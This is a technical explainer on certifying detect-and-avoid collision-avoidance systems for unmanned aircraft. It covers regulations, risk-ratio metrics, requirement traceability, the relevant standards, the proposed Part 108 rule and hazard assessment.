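# Certifying Autonomous Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft: From Safety Requirements to Traceable Software

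## What the system must do and what certification asks for

Detect and avoid (DAA) is the function by which an unmanned aircraft finds other aircraft, judges which of them are dangerous and steers away from those. It replaces a pilot looking out of the window. An operator who keeps a small drone in view can watch for other aircraft, but once the drone flies out of sight, something else has to do this. Aviation authorities generally want proof that it works before they let the drone mix with other traffic. That proof is a chain of written requirements, from a legal duty down to lines of software, with evidence for every link. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the "ownship" and the aircraft it must avoid the "intruder".

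### The duty that the system takes over

In the United States, section 91.113 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out this duty. The text in eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, current in July 2026, requires everyone operating an aircraft to keep watch, when the weather permits, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". This applies under both visual and instrument flight rules. The section also gives priority to the aircraft on the right when two of the same category converge, and requires both to turn right when they meet head-on. A pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear".

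The phrase "well clear" does not specify a distance. Pilots judge it by eye, which software cannot do, so standards bodies have defined it as volumes with dimensions, as Riedel (2025) explains in *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The formula for such a volume belongs with the requirements on threat ranking.

See and avoid is one of several layers of protection against mid-air collision described in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). Airspace design and flight planning are the first layer, for example by putting eastbound aircraft at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Air traffic controllers then separate aircraft that the plan has not kept apart. Where no controller does so, such as near a small airfield, pilots keep clear of one another by eye. The last layer is collision avoidance equipment, which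 works independently of the others. By the survey's figures, jet transports now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours. US general aviation, which relies far more on pilots' eyes and seldom carries such equipment, has a collision about once in 4 million. A system that only matched a pilot's eyesight would start with a collision rate closer to that of general aviation.

In this scheme, an unmanned aircraft must remain well clear of other aircraft and, if that fails, avoid a collision. Remaining well clear means acting early enough that the intruder never comes too near, which leaves a remote pilot time to consult a controller. Collision avoidance is the last resort and acts mostly in the final minute before an impact. Its instructions take priority over the controller's, as pilots' procedures specify for advisories from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS),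 which airliners carry. Riedel traces the separate well-clear function to a concern that, with no pilot on board, collision avoidance alone would not be enough around traffic flying under visual rules.

*RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022) lists the equipment classes in the US standard DO-365B. Class 1 only keeps the ownship well clear, Class 2 adds the collision avoidance system TCAS, and Class 3 uses ACAS Xu, a newer collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An aircraft with only Class 1 equipment therefore has no last-moment protection against collision, even though the equipment is called "detect and avoid".

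Which aircraft the system can detect depends on the equipment they carry. Cooperative aircraft transmit their position through a transponder, a radio that answers interrogations from the ground and other aircraft, or through ADS-B, which broadcasts a position from satellite navigation. Non-cooperative aircraft, typically gliders and ultralights, do not transmit their position. Detecting them requires a sensor that doesn't rely on the intruder's equipment, such as radar or a camera. TCAS has no such sensor, so it cannot detect a glider without a transponder.

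### Near misses and the risk ratio

Mid-air collisions are too rare to count in any practical test, so analysts count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Katz and colleagues explain that using this fixed cylinder lets a simulation treat each aircraft as a point, without modeling wings and fuselages. They put the chance that an NMAC is also a collision at less than one in ten.

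The dimensions have a weaker basis than their long use suggests. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces them to a 1969 study group of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which relied on pilots' own estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses from the year before. A 500-foot miss is a wide margin for a drone with a one-metre wingspan, and researchers have proposed smaller cylinders for small unmanned aircraft. Safety claims that use different cylinders are not directly comparable.

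The standard measure of benefit is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without the system})}$$

Analysts simulate the same encounters once with the system off and once with it on. If 1,000 of them end in an NMAC without the system and 125 with it, the ratio is 0.125. TCAS does about that well when only one of the two aircraft carries it. Katz and colleagues cite earlier modelling that found an eightfold cut in collision risk in that case, and a cut of about 62 times when both aircraft carry TCAS and follow its advice. The numerator includes any NMAC that the system causes by turning a harmless pass into a close one, so a system with a good ratio can still cause some. Analysts measure the earlier of the two jobs with the same ratio, but count losses of well clear instead of NMACs.

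A risk ratio is relative, so it doesn't measure how often NMACs or collisions happen. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of urban air taxis, estimates collisions by multiplying three quantities: the number of NMACs expected without the system, the risk ratio, and the chance that an NMAC is a collision. For example, if an airspace without the system had one NMAC every 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure), a risk ratio of 0.125 and a one-in-ten chance of collision would give one collision every 8 million flight hours. In an airspace with ten times as many close encounters, the same equipment would allow ten times as many collisions.

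### Seven functions and one encounter

NASA's *Collision Avoidance Functional Requirements for Step 1* (2006) sets out, step by step, what the system must do. It came out of Access 5, a project that NASA sponsored from 2004 with industry, the FAA and the Department of Defense to bring high-altitude, long-endurance unmanned aircraft into ordinary US airspace. The team split the task of flying such an aircraft into four functions (aviate, navigate, communicate and avoid hazards) and placed seven subfunctions under "avoid hazards".

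| Function | What the system must do | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Detect | Detect traffic within its surveillance volume | Detections |
| F2 Track | Estimate each aircraft's position and velocity | A track for each aircraft |
| F3 Evaluate | Assess the potential for collision with each track | Collision potential |
| F4 Prioritise | Rank the aircraft that pose a threat | A ranked list |
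| F5 Determine | Find a manoeuvre that prevents a collision | A recommended manoeuvre |
| F6 Command | Start, continue or end a manoeuvre | A command |
| F7 Execute | Fly the commanded manoeuvre | A change in the ownship's motion |

The surveillance volume in F1 is the space the sensors must cover, defined by the detection range and the horizontal and vertical viewing angles.

Suppose the ownship is cruising north at 45,000 feet and a business jet is flying level with it, some way off to the right. F1 detects the jet when its transponder replies. If F1 had detected no aircraft, the pass would have ended at that step. One reply gives only a position, so F2 matches it with earlier replies to build a track with a direction and a speed. F3 projects the track forward to the closest point of approach and compares the result with preset thresholds. At first the paths diverge, and F3 finds no potential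 for collision. Since the ownship is also not manoeuvring, the pass ends there. The loop starts again at the next sensor update, about a second later.

Now the jet turns towards the ownship and the controller doesn't notice. Over the next few cycles the predicted miss distance shrinks until it falls below the threshold, and the process moves on to F4. F4 ranks threats, probably by time to collision, but here there is only one. F5 searches for a manoeuvre that avoids the most urgent threat, and checks how each candidate would change the ownship's distance from other aircraft. A right turn that passes behind the jet would also satisfy the right-of-way rule. F6 issues the command, and F7 passes it to the ordinary flight controls.

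The loop keeps running during the turn. If the jet also turns, F5 may refine or reverse the manoeuvre. When F3 determines that no potential for collision remains and that the ownship is still manoeuvring, the flow skips F4 and F5 and goes to F6, which commands an end to the manoeuvre. None of the seven functions returns the aircraft to its route. NASA left that to normal operations, with a pilot in charge. For unmanned aircraft, Katz and colleagues list an automatic return that avoids creating new conflicts as work still to be done.

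The document is historical, and its scope was narrow even in 2006. Step 1 of Access 5 covered only flight at or above 43,000 feet, under air traffic control and among cooperative traffic. The team also assumed that the aircraft would make no avoidance manoeuvre on its own, so a remote pilot carried out F6. Many of the document's numbers are borrowed from TCAS or left as "TBD", and according to the cover sheet, some of the material still needs support from simulation. NASA expected the seven functions to hold for the later steps at lower altitudes, and nothing in their wording ties them to a height or a type of sensor, but the values attached to them should not be assumed to carry over. The flow also does not separate avoiding collisions from staying well clear. It has a single evaluation of collision potential, so a designer who must also keep the ownship well clear has to add a second, earlier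 threshold.

### From operational need to tested code

The requirement "The system shall track the detected traffic" is valid but too general for a programmer to implement. NASA's *Functional Requirements Document for HALE UAS Operations in the NAS Step 1*, the project's parent document, describes one way to break such requirements down. Operational requirements describe where and under which rules the aircraft will fly. Functional requirements name the tasks that follow from them, performance requirements quantify those tasks, and design requirements are what engineers "build to" or "code to". Access 5 did not write design requirements because it was not certifying a particular aircraft.

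Software certification uses more levels of requirements than the NASA documents do, and it defines "low-level" differently. NASA's "low-level functional requirements", such as F1 to F7, still describe the whole system. In software certification, a low-level requirement is one that a programmer can code without further information. The table traces F3 through all the levels. Its first two rows paraphrase NASA's requirements, and the others are illustrations.

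| Rung | Example |
|---|---|
| Operational need | The aircraft must operate safely and comply with the flight rules, see and avoid included |
| System requirement | The system shall evaluate the potential for collision with each aircraft it tracks |
| System requirement allocated to software | The threat software shall evaluate every track at each sensor update |
| High-level requirement (HLR) | For each track, the software shall predict the time and distance of closest approach, and flag the track if both are below set thresholds |
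| Low-level requirement (LLR) | From relative position **r** and relative velocity **v**, return t = −(**r**·**v**)/(**v**·**v**); return 0 if t is negative or if **v**·**v** is below a stated constant |
| Code | The routine that computes t |
| Test | For an intruder 6,000 feet ahead, closing at 600 feet per second, t is 10 seconds |

The last clause of the LLR does not come from any higher-level requirement. It covers two aircraft flying side by side at the same speed, a case in which the formula divides by zero. Returning 0 treats the intruder as being at its closest now, which keeps an aircraft 300 feet away on the list of threats, whereas returning "no approach" would drop it. Behaviour first introduced at a lower level is called a derived requirement. Its author must justify it and send it back to the people assessing safety, who may see a hazard that the programmer missed. Every other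 requirement needs a trace link, a recorded connection to the requirement above it and to the code and tests below.

Validation determines whether the requirements are correct, complete, unambiguous and verifiable, and verification determines whether the product meets them. The test in the table only verifies the routine, so it would still pass if the thresholds in the HLR were far too small.

Each part of the ladder has its governing document:

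- ARP4754B, from the standards body SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and systems, down to the point where requirements pass to software and hardware.
- ARP4761A, also from SAE, gives the methods for assessing their safety.
- DO-178C, from the US standards organisation RTCA, covers software from the HLRs to the tests.
- DO-254, also from RTCA, does the same work for electronic hardware.

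How much evidence the standards require depends on an assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, which reflects the harm a fault could cause. The Access 5 team used older editions, DO-178B and the original ARP4761, and left the software level blank.

These are process documents, and an applicant could follow every one of them and still build a system that avoids too few collisions. Minimum operational performance standards set the required performance and the tests for it. Regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers agree on these standards through RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. For TCAS and its successor ACAS X, as Katz and colleagues note, the standards even include the decision logic, as pseudocode or program code. The FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency then adopts the standard, with changes where it sees fit, in a technical standard order for equipment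 makers. Installing the equipment on a given type of aircraft requires further approval, in the form of a type certificate or a supplement to one. Riedel points out that complying with such standards is voluntary. Most applicants do so anyway, because when an authority already accepts a standard as a means of compliance, or a way of showing that a product meets a rule, they don't have to argue for a method of their own.

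The authority also judges the standard itself. For DO-365B, the FAA drew on two bodies of work. Serres and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated at least a million encounters for each scenario, assuming equipment that met only the standard's minimum performance and did not fail. The research organisation MITRE analysed equipment failures in fault trees and a hazard assessment.

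## Choosing the rules, the standard and the safety target

An applicant cannot write useful requirements for detection range or turn rate until it has agreed with the authority on how the finished system will be judged. They must agree on the operating rule, the standard used as the means of compliance, and the numerical safety target. The standard is usually the easiest to settle because the aircraft's size, the airspace and the likely traffic rule out most candidates.

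### Size, airspace and traffic

Airspace is divided into lettered classes. In the United States, class A is the high-level airspace where airliners fly under instrument flight rules. Classes B, C and D surround airports with control towers, with class B around the busiest. Class E is the remaining controlled airspace, and class G is uncontrolled. Where airliners fly, closing speeds are high, so the sensors must detect other aircraft from further away. The intruder probably also carries TCAS, so the two systems must coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends. Riedel cites simulations in which two equipped aircraft that did not coordinate were more likely to collide than a pair with only one equipped aircraft.

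Standards for small drones avoid the need to coordinate by having only the drone manoeuvre. They limit its largest dimension to 25 feet, assuming that the pilot of a crewed aircraft will not see anything so small. They also assume that the drone has no transponder and does not broadcast its position. Riedel warns that a bright strobe light could let the pilot see the drone, and the pilot might then turn as well.

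European applicants classify airspace by risk using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. SORA applies to operations too risky for the simplest category of drone flight but not risky enough to need a fully certified aircraft. It assigns an air risk class, from ARC-a (the lowest risk) to ARC-d, where the drone is likely to meet crewed traffic, possibly airliners. From ARC-b upwards, the operator must have some form of detect and avoid (DAA). In ARC-b and ARC-c, human observers can provide this if they meet the same performance requirements, which gets harder as the risk rises.

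The table compares the main standards, based largely on Riedel's April 2025 review. It gives well-clear sizes as a horizontal radius and a vertical distance above and below the aircraft.

| Standard | Aircraft and airspace | Well clear | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-365C | Over 55 lb, on instrument flight rules, mostly above 400 ft in classes B to E and G | 4,000 ft and 450 ft, plus a 35-second time threshold | Sensor performance and alert timing for staying well clear |
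| DO-386 / ED-275 (ACAS Xu) | Large unmanned aircraft, in the same airspace as DO-365C | As DO-365C | The decision logic, for staying well clear and avoiding collisions |
| DO-396 (ACAS sXu) | Up to 25 ft across, above 400 ft, outside class A and ARC-d | 2,000 ft and 250 ft | The decision logic, with one type of alert for both jobs |
| ASTM F3442 (2023) | Up to 25 ft across and under 100 knots; below about 1,200 ft in classes E and G, 400 to 500 ft in B, C and D | 2,000 ft and 250 ft | Risk ratios and failure limits for the whole system |
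| ED-271 | Remotely piloted aircraft on instrument flight rules in classes A to C | 3,038 ft and 500 ft, as a spheroid | System functions and protected volumes, without alert thresholds |

The DO-365C sizes are for cooperative intruders en route, while the ED-271 sizes are for intruders that do not report a collision avoidance system. Risk ratios under ED-271 and F3442 are not comparable, because ED-271 uses a taller NMAC cylinder, 150 feet vertically instead of 100. When Riedel wrote, EUROCAE was extending ED-271 to all airspace classes and drafting an accompanying equipment standard.

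Riedel places ACAS sXu above 400 feet, but ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442, 2023) lists it as a reference architecture. A drone flying below 400 feet could therefore use the ACAS sXu logic to meet F3442.

### Standards that set a threshold and standards that supply the logic

F3442 requires the complete system, including any human pilot in the loop, to keep its risk ratios below stated limits. The applicant specifies the sensors, tracking, alert times and manoeuvres used to achieve this, and must also choose a set of simulated encounters that the authority accepts as representative of the airspace. The only limit F3442 sets on alert timing is that the alert must come no later than the moment the intruder breaches well clear. The standard's example simulations also yield surveillance requirements, and according to Riedel, a surveillance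 system that meets them can count as meeting the risk ratios without new encounter simulations.

DO-386 and DO-396, which belong to the ACAS X family, prescribe an algorithm that its designers computed in advance and stored in lookup tables. The applicant doesn't have to invent a rule for when to turn, but must show that the software reproduces the published logic and that the sensors and the aircraft perform as the logic assumes. The standards still leave much to specify. DO-386 does not cover the remote pilot's display or automatic manoeuvring, although ACAS Xu produces outputs that an autopilot could follow. DO-396 lets the applicant put the equipment on the drone, on the ground or on both, but an applicant who puts any of it on the ground must deal with the loss of the link. DO-396 also requires a sensor for non-cooperative aircraft wherever the operator can expect the drone to meet them.

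An algorithm standard supplies requirements close to the level of code. A threshold standard supplies a few requirements close to the operational need, and the applicant writes everything from there down to the code.

DO-365C lies between the two. It defines a zone in which the system must alert, another in which it must not, and a third in between where it may, but it doesn't specify an algorithm for producing the alerts. A system can meet these zone and timing requirements and still have a poor risk ratio, because its logic, sensors and display also affect the outcome. According to the scope statement of RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), committee members were concerned during the original drafting that they had no top-level performance requirement to which they could trace the lower ones, and no formal safety analysis to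 guide them. The FAA responded by commissioning a safety panel to determine when each equipment class is sufficient. An applicant who uses DO-365C should still write a top-level requirement, so that the lower ones trace to it and not just to a table of alert times.

### The risk-ratio thresholds

The 2023 edition of F3442 sets these limits for low-risk and medium-risk airspace:

| Measure | Intruder broadcasting ADS-B | Non-cooperative or transponder-only intruder |
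|---|---|---|
| NMAC risk ratio | 0.18 or less | 0.30 or less |
| Loss-of-well-clear ratio | 0.40 or less | 0.50 or less |

Under the second row, a system can't pass on last-second escapes alone, because it must provide part of the safety benefit before the intruder breaches well clear. Because the limits for the two kinds of intruder are separate, a system also can't use excellent results against broadcasting aircraft to make up for poor results against those that don't broadcast.

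ASTM took the ratios from work by an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) panel and applied them to a smaller well-clear volume. The 0.18 also matches a target for crewed aircraft. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives ICAO's targets for TCAS-equivalent systems as 0.18 against unequipped intruders and 0.04 against equipped ones.

These ratios assume that nothing breaks, so F3442 limits failures separately. Class 1 equipment, for low-risk airspace, may lose its function less than once in 100 flight hours and give hazardously misleading information less than once in 1,000. For Class 2 equipment, in medium-risk airspace, both limits are ten times stricter. (DO-365 uses the same class names for different things.)

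SORA measures risk differently. It uses the term *tactical mitigation* for avoiding traffic during the flight. According to *Anexo D Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigaciones tacticas* (2024), this mitigation is meant to close the gap between the risk left after planning and the safety objective for the airspace. Practitioners usually quote the version 2.0 targets as risk ratios of 0.66 in ARC-b, 0.33 in ARC-c and 0.1 in ARC-d, with no target in ARC-a. JARUS has since issued version 2.5, and applicants should use the figures from the edition their authority applies.

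A system that meets ASTM's ratio of 0.30 can still miss a SORA target of 0.33. ASTM notes that SORA's ratios cover the total system, including failures, while its own exclude failed sensors, lost links and pilots who do not respond. Suppose a system achieves 0.30 when everything works, but the remote pilot fails to act in one encounter out of ten, and the system gives no benefit in those encounters. The total ratio is then 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, which misses the SORA target.

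ASTM now marks the 2023 edition as historical, and the edition in force is F3442-25, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). Its published scope contains no thresholds, so an applicant should check the full text before citing 0.18 and 0.30 as current. The definitions of the events behind these ratios may also have changed. *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), the plan for the next revision, mentions "new probabilistic definitions" of loss of well clear and of the stand-in for a collision. A ratio of 0.30 based on a fixed cylinder is not equivalent to a ratio of 0.30 based on a probabilistic definition.

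The 2025 scope adds the condition that encounters with crewed aircraft should occur no more than once every four days on average. An operator with a large fleet should agree with the authority on whether this limit applies to each drone or to the whole fleet. The scope also presents the standard as a way to satisfy the intent of "see and avoid", but not as a basis for a technical standard order. An applicant therefore can't rely on buying equipment with that approval and has to make the case for the whole system.

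ASTM will reconsider the ratios in the next revision, and the research it plans to review suggests that they are strict enough. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) simulated pairs of crewed aircraft whose pilots look out for each other, and estimated NMAC risk ratios between 0.004 and 0.24, all below the 0.30 that F3442 allows. The study still rated F3442 as at least as safe, because an NMAC with a small drone is less likely to be an actual collision. After that adjustment, the drone's figure falls within the range for crewed pairs, but it is worse than what pilots achieve in the most favourable conditions.

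*Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), from the FAA-funded university research alliance ASSURE, reached a similar conclusion from flight tests. ASSURE used eye-tracking glasses to record how pilots scan for traffic, then simulated thousands of encounters with a model based on 137 pilots. The report still awaits FAA review. Both studies use the lookout of two pilots as the benchmark, although collision figures for general aviation show that this lookout does not reliably prevent collisions.

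### The proposed Part 108

In the United States, the operating rule is about to change. A drone under 55 pounds now flies under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires it to give way to all other aircraft and stay within its operator's sight. An operator who wants to fly it out of sight needs a waiver and must explain how the drone will avoid traffic. The FAA had granted more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Most of them rely on ADS-B In, a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast.

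The FAA published its proposal for a standing rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It would allow flights beyond visual line of sight up to 400 feet above the ground by drones of up to 1,320 pounds with payload, as Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025), in *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, explain. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the provisions on traffic. Drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft except when the crewed aircraft is:

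- broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device;
- in class B or C airspace;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated kind.

The drone would have to detect non-cooperative aircraft only in class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas, so elsewhere it may have to yield to an aircraft it cannot detect. For example, a glider without ADS-B that is landing at a rural airfield keeps its right of way, but the drone is not required to be able to detect it. An applicant who flies near small airfields would have to address this risk, for instance by keeping the route well away from them.

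The proposal also uses "non-cooperative" more broadly than F3442, to mean any aircraft that is not broadcasting its position, even one with a working transponder. F3442 classes such an aircraft as cooperative but applies the looser 0.30 limit to encounters with it. A requirements document that draws on both should define the term once.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed the right-of-way change. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days to ask about alternatives to ADS-B, including whether suitable devices exist and whether they should warn a pilot when they fail. The final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA missed its 7 December deadline to issue the rule, which was still under review the next day. Until the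 rule is issued, the waiver remains the legal basis for a small drone, and anyone designing to Part 108 is working from a draft.

### Who should detect whom

Drone makers argue that crewed aircraft should make themselves detectable. ADS-B In detects a broadcasting aircraft miles away and gives its position and speed, and the makers GAO interviewed consider it the most effective technology available. Cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar limits the operator to one place. Extra sensors also add weight, which makes a drone more dangerous in a collision. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, adds that years of individual waivers have kept operations from growing.

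Pilots of crewed aircraft reply that many of them can't broadcast their position. Gliders and ultralights often have no electrical system to power the equipment, and some military and police aircraft may lawfully switch theirs off. Hills block the signal at low altitude, and if satellite navigation were jammed, a drone with no other sensor couldn't detect nearby aircraft. The FAA's answer is a cheap portable device, but in government tests, a transmitter's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure could all weaken its signal. The FAA has had a standard for an earlier low-cost beacon for some time, but no manufacturer has produced one.

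AOPA (2025), the association of some 300,000 US aircraft owners and pilots, proposes that every drone flying out of sight should detect all aircraft. It also wants to keep the present right-of-way rules, which are based on manoeuvrability, as Ryan reports. Opponents call the sensors prohibitively expensive and say that nobody has adequately shown their safety value. GAO found that the FAA has already approved operators who combine ADS-B In with acoustic sensors or ground radar, which weakens the objection that detecting all aircraft can't be done. GAO's findings do not show that such systems are affordable across a large fleet.

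A deeper problem with the right-of-way change is that a pilot can't give way to a drone that is too small to see. ASSURE assumes that pilots typically can't see small drones, and F3442 relies on the same assumption when it makes the drone the only aircraft that manoeuvres. The FAA raised a similar objection when discussing an earlier recommendation by its advisory committee, telling GAO that the ability of non-broadcasting aircraft to give way was a challenge. A rule can transfer the legal duty to the crewed pilot, but it doesn't reduce the risk of collision unless that pilot has some means of finding the drone.

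GAO took no position on right of way. It recommended only that the FAA set out specific actions, with clear roles and technical milestones, for a future airspace in which drones and other aircraft exchange positions electronically. The Department of Transportation agreed. ASTM has begun work on its *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*, for systems that detect only cooperative traffic. Its risk criteria may differ from those in F3442.

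### A 20 kg delivery drone at 300 feet

One example is a delivery drone that weighs 20 kg (44 pounds) with its parcel, measures three metres across and cruises at 50 knots. It flies at 300 feet in uncontrolled airspace, from a depot at the edge of a town to nearby farms. F3442 fits this operation. DO-365C and ACAS Xu are for larger aircraft that fly higher, and ED-271 covers flights under instrument flight rules in controlled airspace.

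Suppose the operator applies for a waiver now and, with the authority's consent, offers the 2023 edition of F3442 as the basis. The farmland counts as low-risk airspace and the town as medium-risk, so a drone that crosses both needs Class 2 equipment. It has to meet 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast and 0.30 against those that don't, so it must carry or have access to a second kind of sensor. Under F3442, the authority may drop the requirement to detect non-broadcasting aircraft if the operator can show that they are extremely rare along the route. Crop dusters working the same farms would make that hard to show.

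Under Part 108 as proposed, the same drone is well within the weight and height limits. Over the farms, and over any part of the town below Category 5, it must detect and yield to only those aircraft that broadcast their position, so an ADS-B receiver would be enough. If the route crossed a Category 5 district, the drone would need the second sensor again, unless the operator flew around the district.

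Suppose, using invented numbers, that simulated flights without any DAA produce 1,000 NMACs, 800 with aircraft that broadcast and 200 with aircraft that don't. A system that just meets F3442 leaves 144 of the first group and 60 of the second, or 204 in all. The FAA's summary of Part 108 gives no risk ratio, but if the ADS-B-only drone also achieves 0.18 against broadcasting aircraft, it leaves the same 144 plus all 200 of the others, or 344 in all. To bring that total down to 204, the crewed pilots would have to spot a three-metre drone in time to prevent 140 of those 200 NMACs.

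## Assessing hazards and setting the assurance level

The risk ratios in F3442 describe a working system. Before anyone writes a software requirement, a safety assessment has to establish how the system can fail, how much harm each failure could do and how rare each failure must be. Under ARP4761A, engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function can fail and rates the worst effect of each failure. They then examine a proposed design, often with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. From this analysis, they set the assurance level for each piece of software and derive some of its requirements. Once the system exists, they repeat the analysis with real design and test data.

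### How a detect and avoid function can fail

Engineers define a failure condition by its effect, whatever the cause. A DAA function has five that matter:

| Failure condition | Example | How it leads to a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Announced loss | The radar fails and the remote pilot gets a warning | An intruder arrives before the drone can land or leave the area |
| Unannounced loss | The tracker freezes and the display shows an empty sky | The same, but nobody knows to land, and the fault may last for several flights |
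| False threat | A radar reflection becomes a track, and the drone turns away from it | The needless turn may point the drone at real traffic |
| Late or wrong manoeuvre | A sign error makes the drone climb towards an intruder above it | An encounter that the system should have resolved ends in a collision |
| Induced collision | The drone turns away from one aircraft into the path of another | A pass that would have been harmless ends in a collision |

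Published definitions classify alerting problems differently. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (1993) calls an advisory "false" if a false track or a malfunction caused it, and "incorrect" if a threat is present but a failure makes the advised manoeuvre reduce the separation. NASA adds the nuisance alert, in which a real aircraft is nearby but no manoeuvre is necessary. A nuisance alert can occur without a fault, so fault-tree analysis will not identify it. The *Functional Hazard Assessment/Preliminary System Safety Assessment (FHA/PSSA) Report for Military UAV* has fault trees for lost, erroneous and delayed separation, and another for deliberate deviation from a separation instruction. The DAA equivalent of deliberate deviation is a remote pilot rejecting good advice, which belongs in the assessment if the pilot has to approve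 each manoeuvre.

### From severity to assurance level

The table shows how severity, failure rate and software level usually correspond for large crewed aircraft. The last column gives the number of DO-178C objectives, followed in brackets by the number that someone other than the author of the work must check.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
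| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 (30) |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 (18) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much higher workload | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 (5) |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 (2) |
| No safety effect | None | None | E | 0 |

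At level D, the developer must test the software against its HLRs but need not verify the LLRs or review the code. Level C requires both, along with tests against the LLRs and a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. Levels B and A make that measure stricter and require independent people to do more of the checking.

Engineers can estimate how quickly hardware wears out. A software error is present from the first flight and appears whenever the inputs trigger it, so nobody can credibly claim that it will occur only once in 10 million hours. Engineers use the assurance level in place of that number, as evidence of how carefully people developed the software rather than a measure of how often it fails.

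The severity definitions also need adapting, because they were written for crewed aircraft. ASTM's safety assessment practice, F3230, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several occupants, or kill or incapacitate a member of the flight crew. Taken literally, this definition excludes anything that happens to an empty aircraft. Anyone assessing a DAA function therefore has to count the people in the other aircraft.

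### Losing the function with no pilot on board

On crewed aircraft, the loss of TCAS generally rates as Minor, which allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. The 1993 FAA circular describes TCAS as a "supplement to the pilot", who has the main responsibility for avoiding collisions, with help from air traffic control. The rating makes sense because that pilot can still look out for other aircraft if TCAS fails. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to do this, and NASA warned that the limit might therefore have to be significantly stricter.

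How much stricter the assurance level should be depends on which other layers of protection remain. Above 43,000 feet, a controller still separates the traffic. A delivery drone at 300 feet in uncontrolled airspace has no controller, and the pilot of a crop duster is unlikely to see it. Losing collision avoidance could reasonably rate as Major in the first case and Hazardous in the second.

*UAS Surveillance Criticality* (Allen, Arnold and colleagues, 2016), a six-university study for the FAA, tested this idea. The team started with the assurance levels of surveillance equipment on crewed aircraft and replaced the pilot's eyes with an air-to-air radar on the unmanned aircraft. They then used fault trees and a hazard analysis to find where that equipment was no longer good enough. ADS-B and TCAS were acceptable in airspace classes A, B and C, where controllers are active and aircraft must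 carry equipment. In the lower classes, ADS-B would need a higher assurance level. The team found transponder failures to be high-risk in every airspace, and field data suggested significant ADS-B signal dropouts in service.

Some of the equipment in question is on the intruder, so the applicant can't raise its assurance level. Two receivers on the ownship don't help if both depend on the intruder's transponder. The applicant can, however, add a sensor that doesn't rely on the intruder's equipment.

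### Why a wrong command is worse than no command

Losing the function does harm only if an encounter occurs meanwhile. Suppose that the ownship meets an aircraft on a collision course once in 100,000 flight hours, and that the function is unavailable for one hour in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, they coincide once in 100 million hours:

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8} \text{ per flight hour}$$

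The figure of 1 in 1,000 is realistic for a long-endurance aircraft. NASA suggested a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours for an aircraft that stays airborne for more than 24 hours. If a failure occurs at a random point in a 24-hour flight and the aircraft completes the flight, the function is unavailable for an average of 12 hours in every 10,000, or about 0.12% of the time.

With the same failure rate, a drone that lands within half an hour of a warning is exposed for half an hour per 10,000 hours, and the product falls to 1 in 2 billion. If nobody notices the fault until an inspection every 100 hours, the average exposure is 50 hours and the product rises to 1 in 20 million. The warning therefore makes the product 100 times smaller, which is a strong reason to require fault detection. NASA left its own limit on undetected faults as "TBD".

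Now suppose that the fault produces an unwanted turn instead, again once in 10,000 hours. Another aircraft is close enough for the turn to matter during one hour in 100, and one such turn in ten ends on a collision course:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-7} \text{ per flight hour}$$

That is ten times the figure for the long-endurance aircraft that flies on without its DAA function. The inputs are invented, but the reason for the difference applies generally. A wrong command can cause a collision with an aircraft that is merely nearby, while losing the function leads to a collision only if another aircraft is already on a collision course, which is rare.

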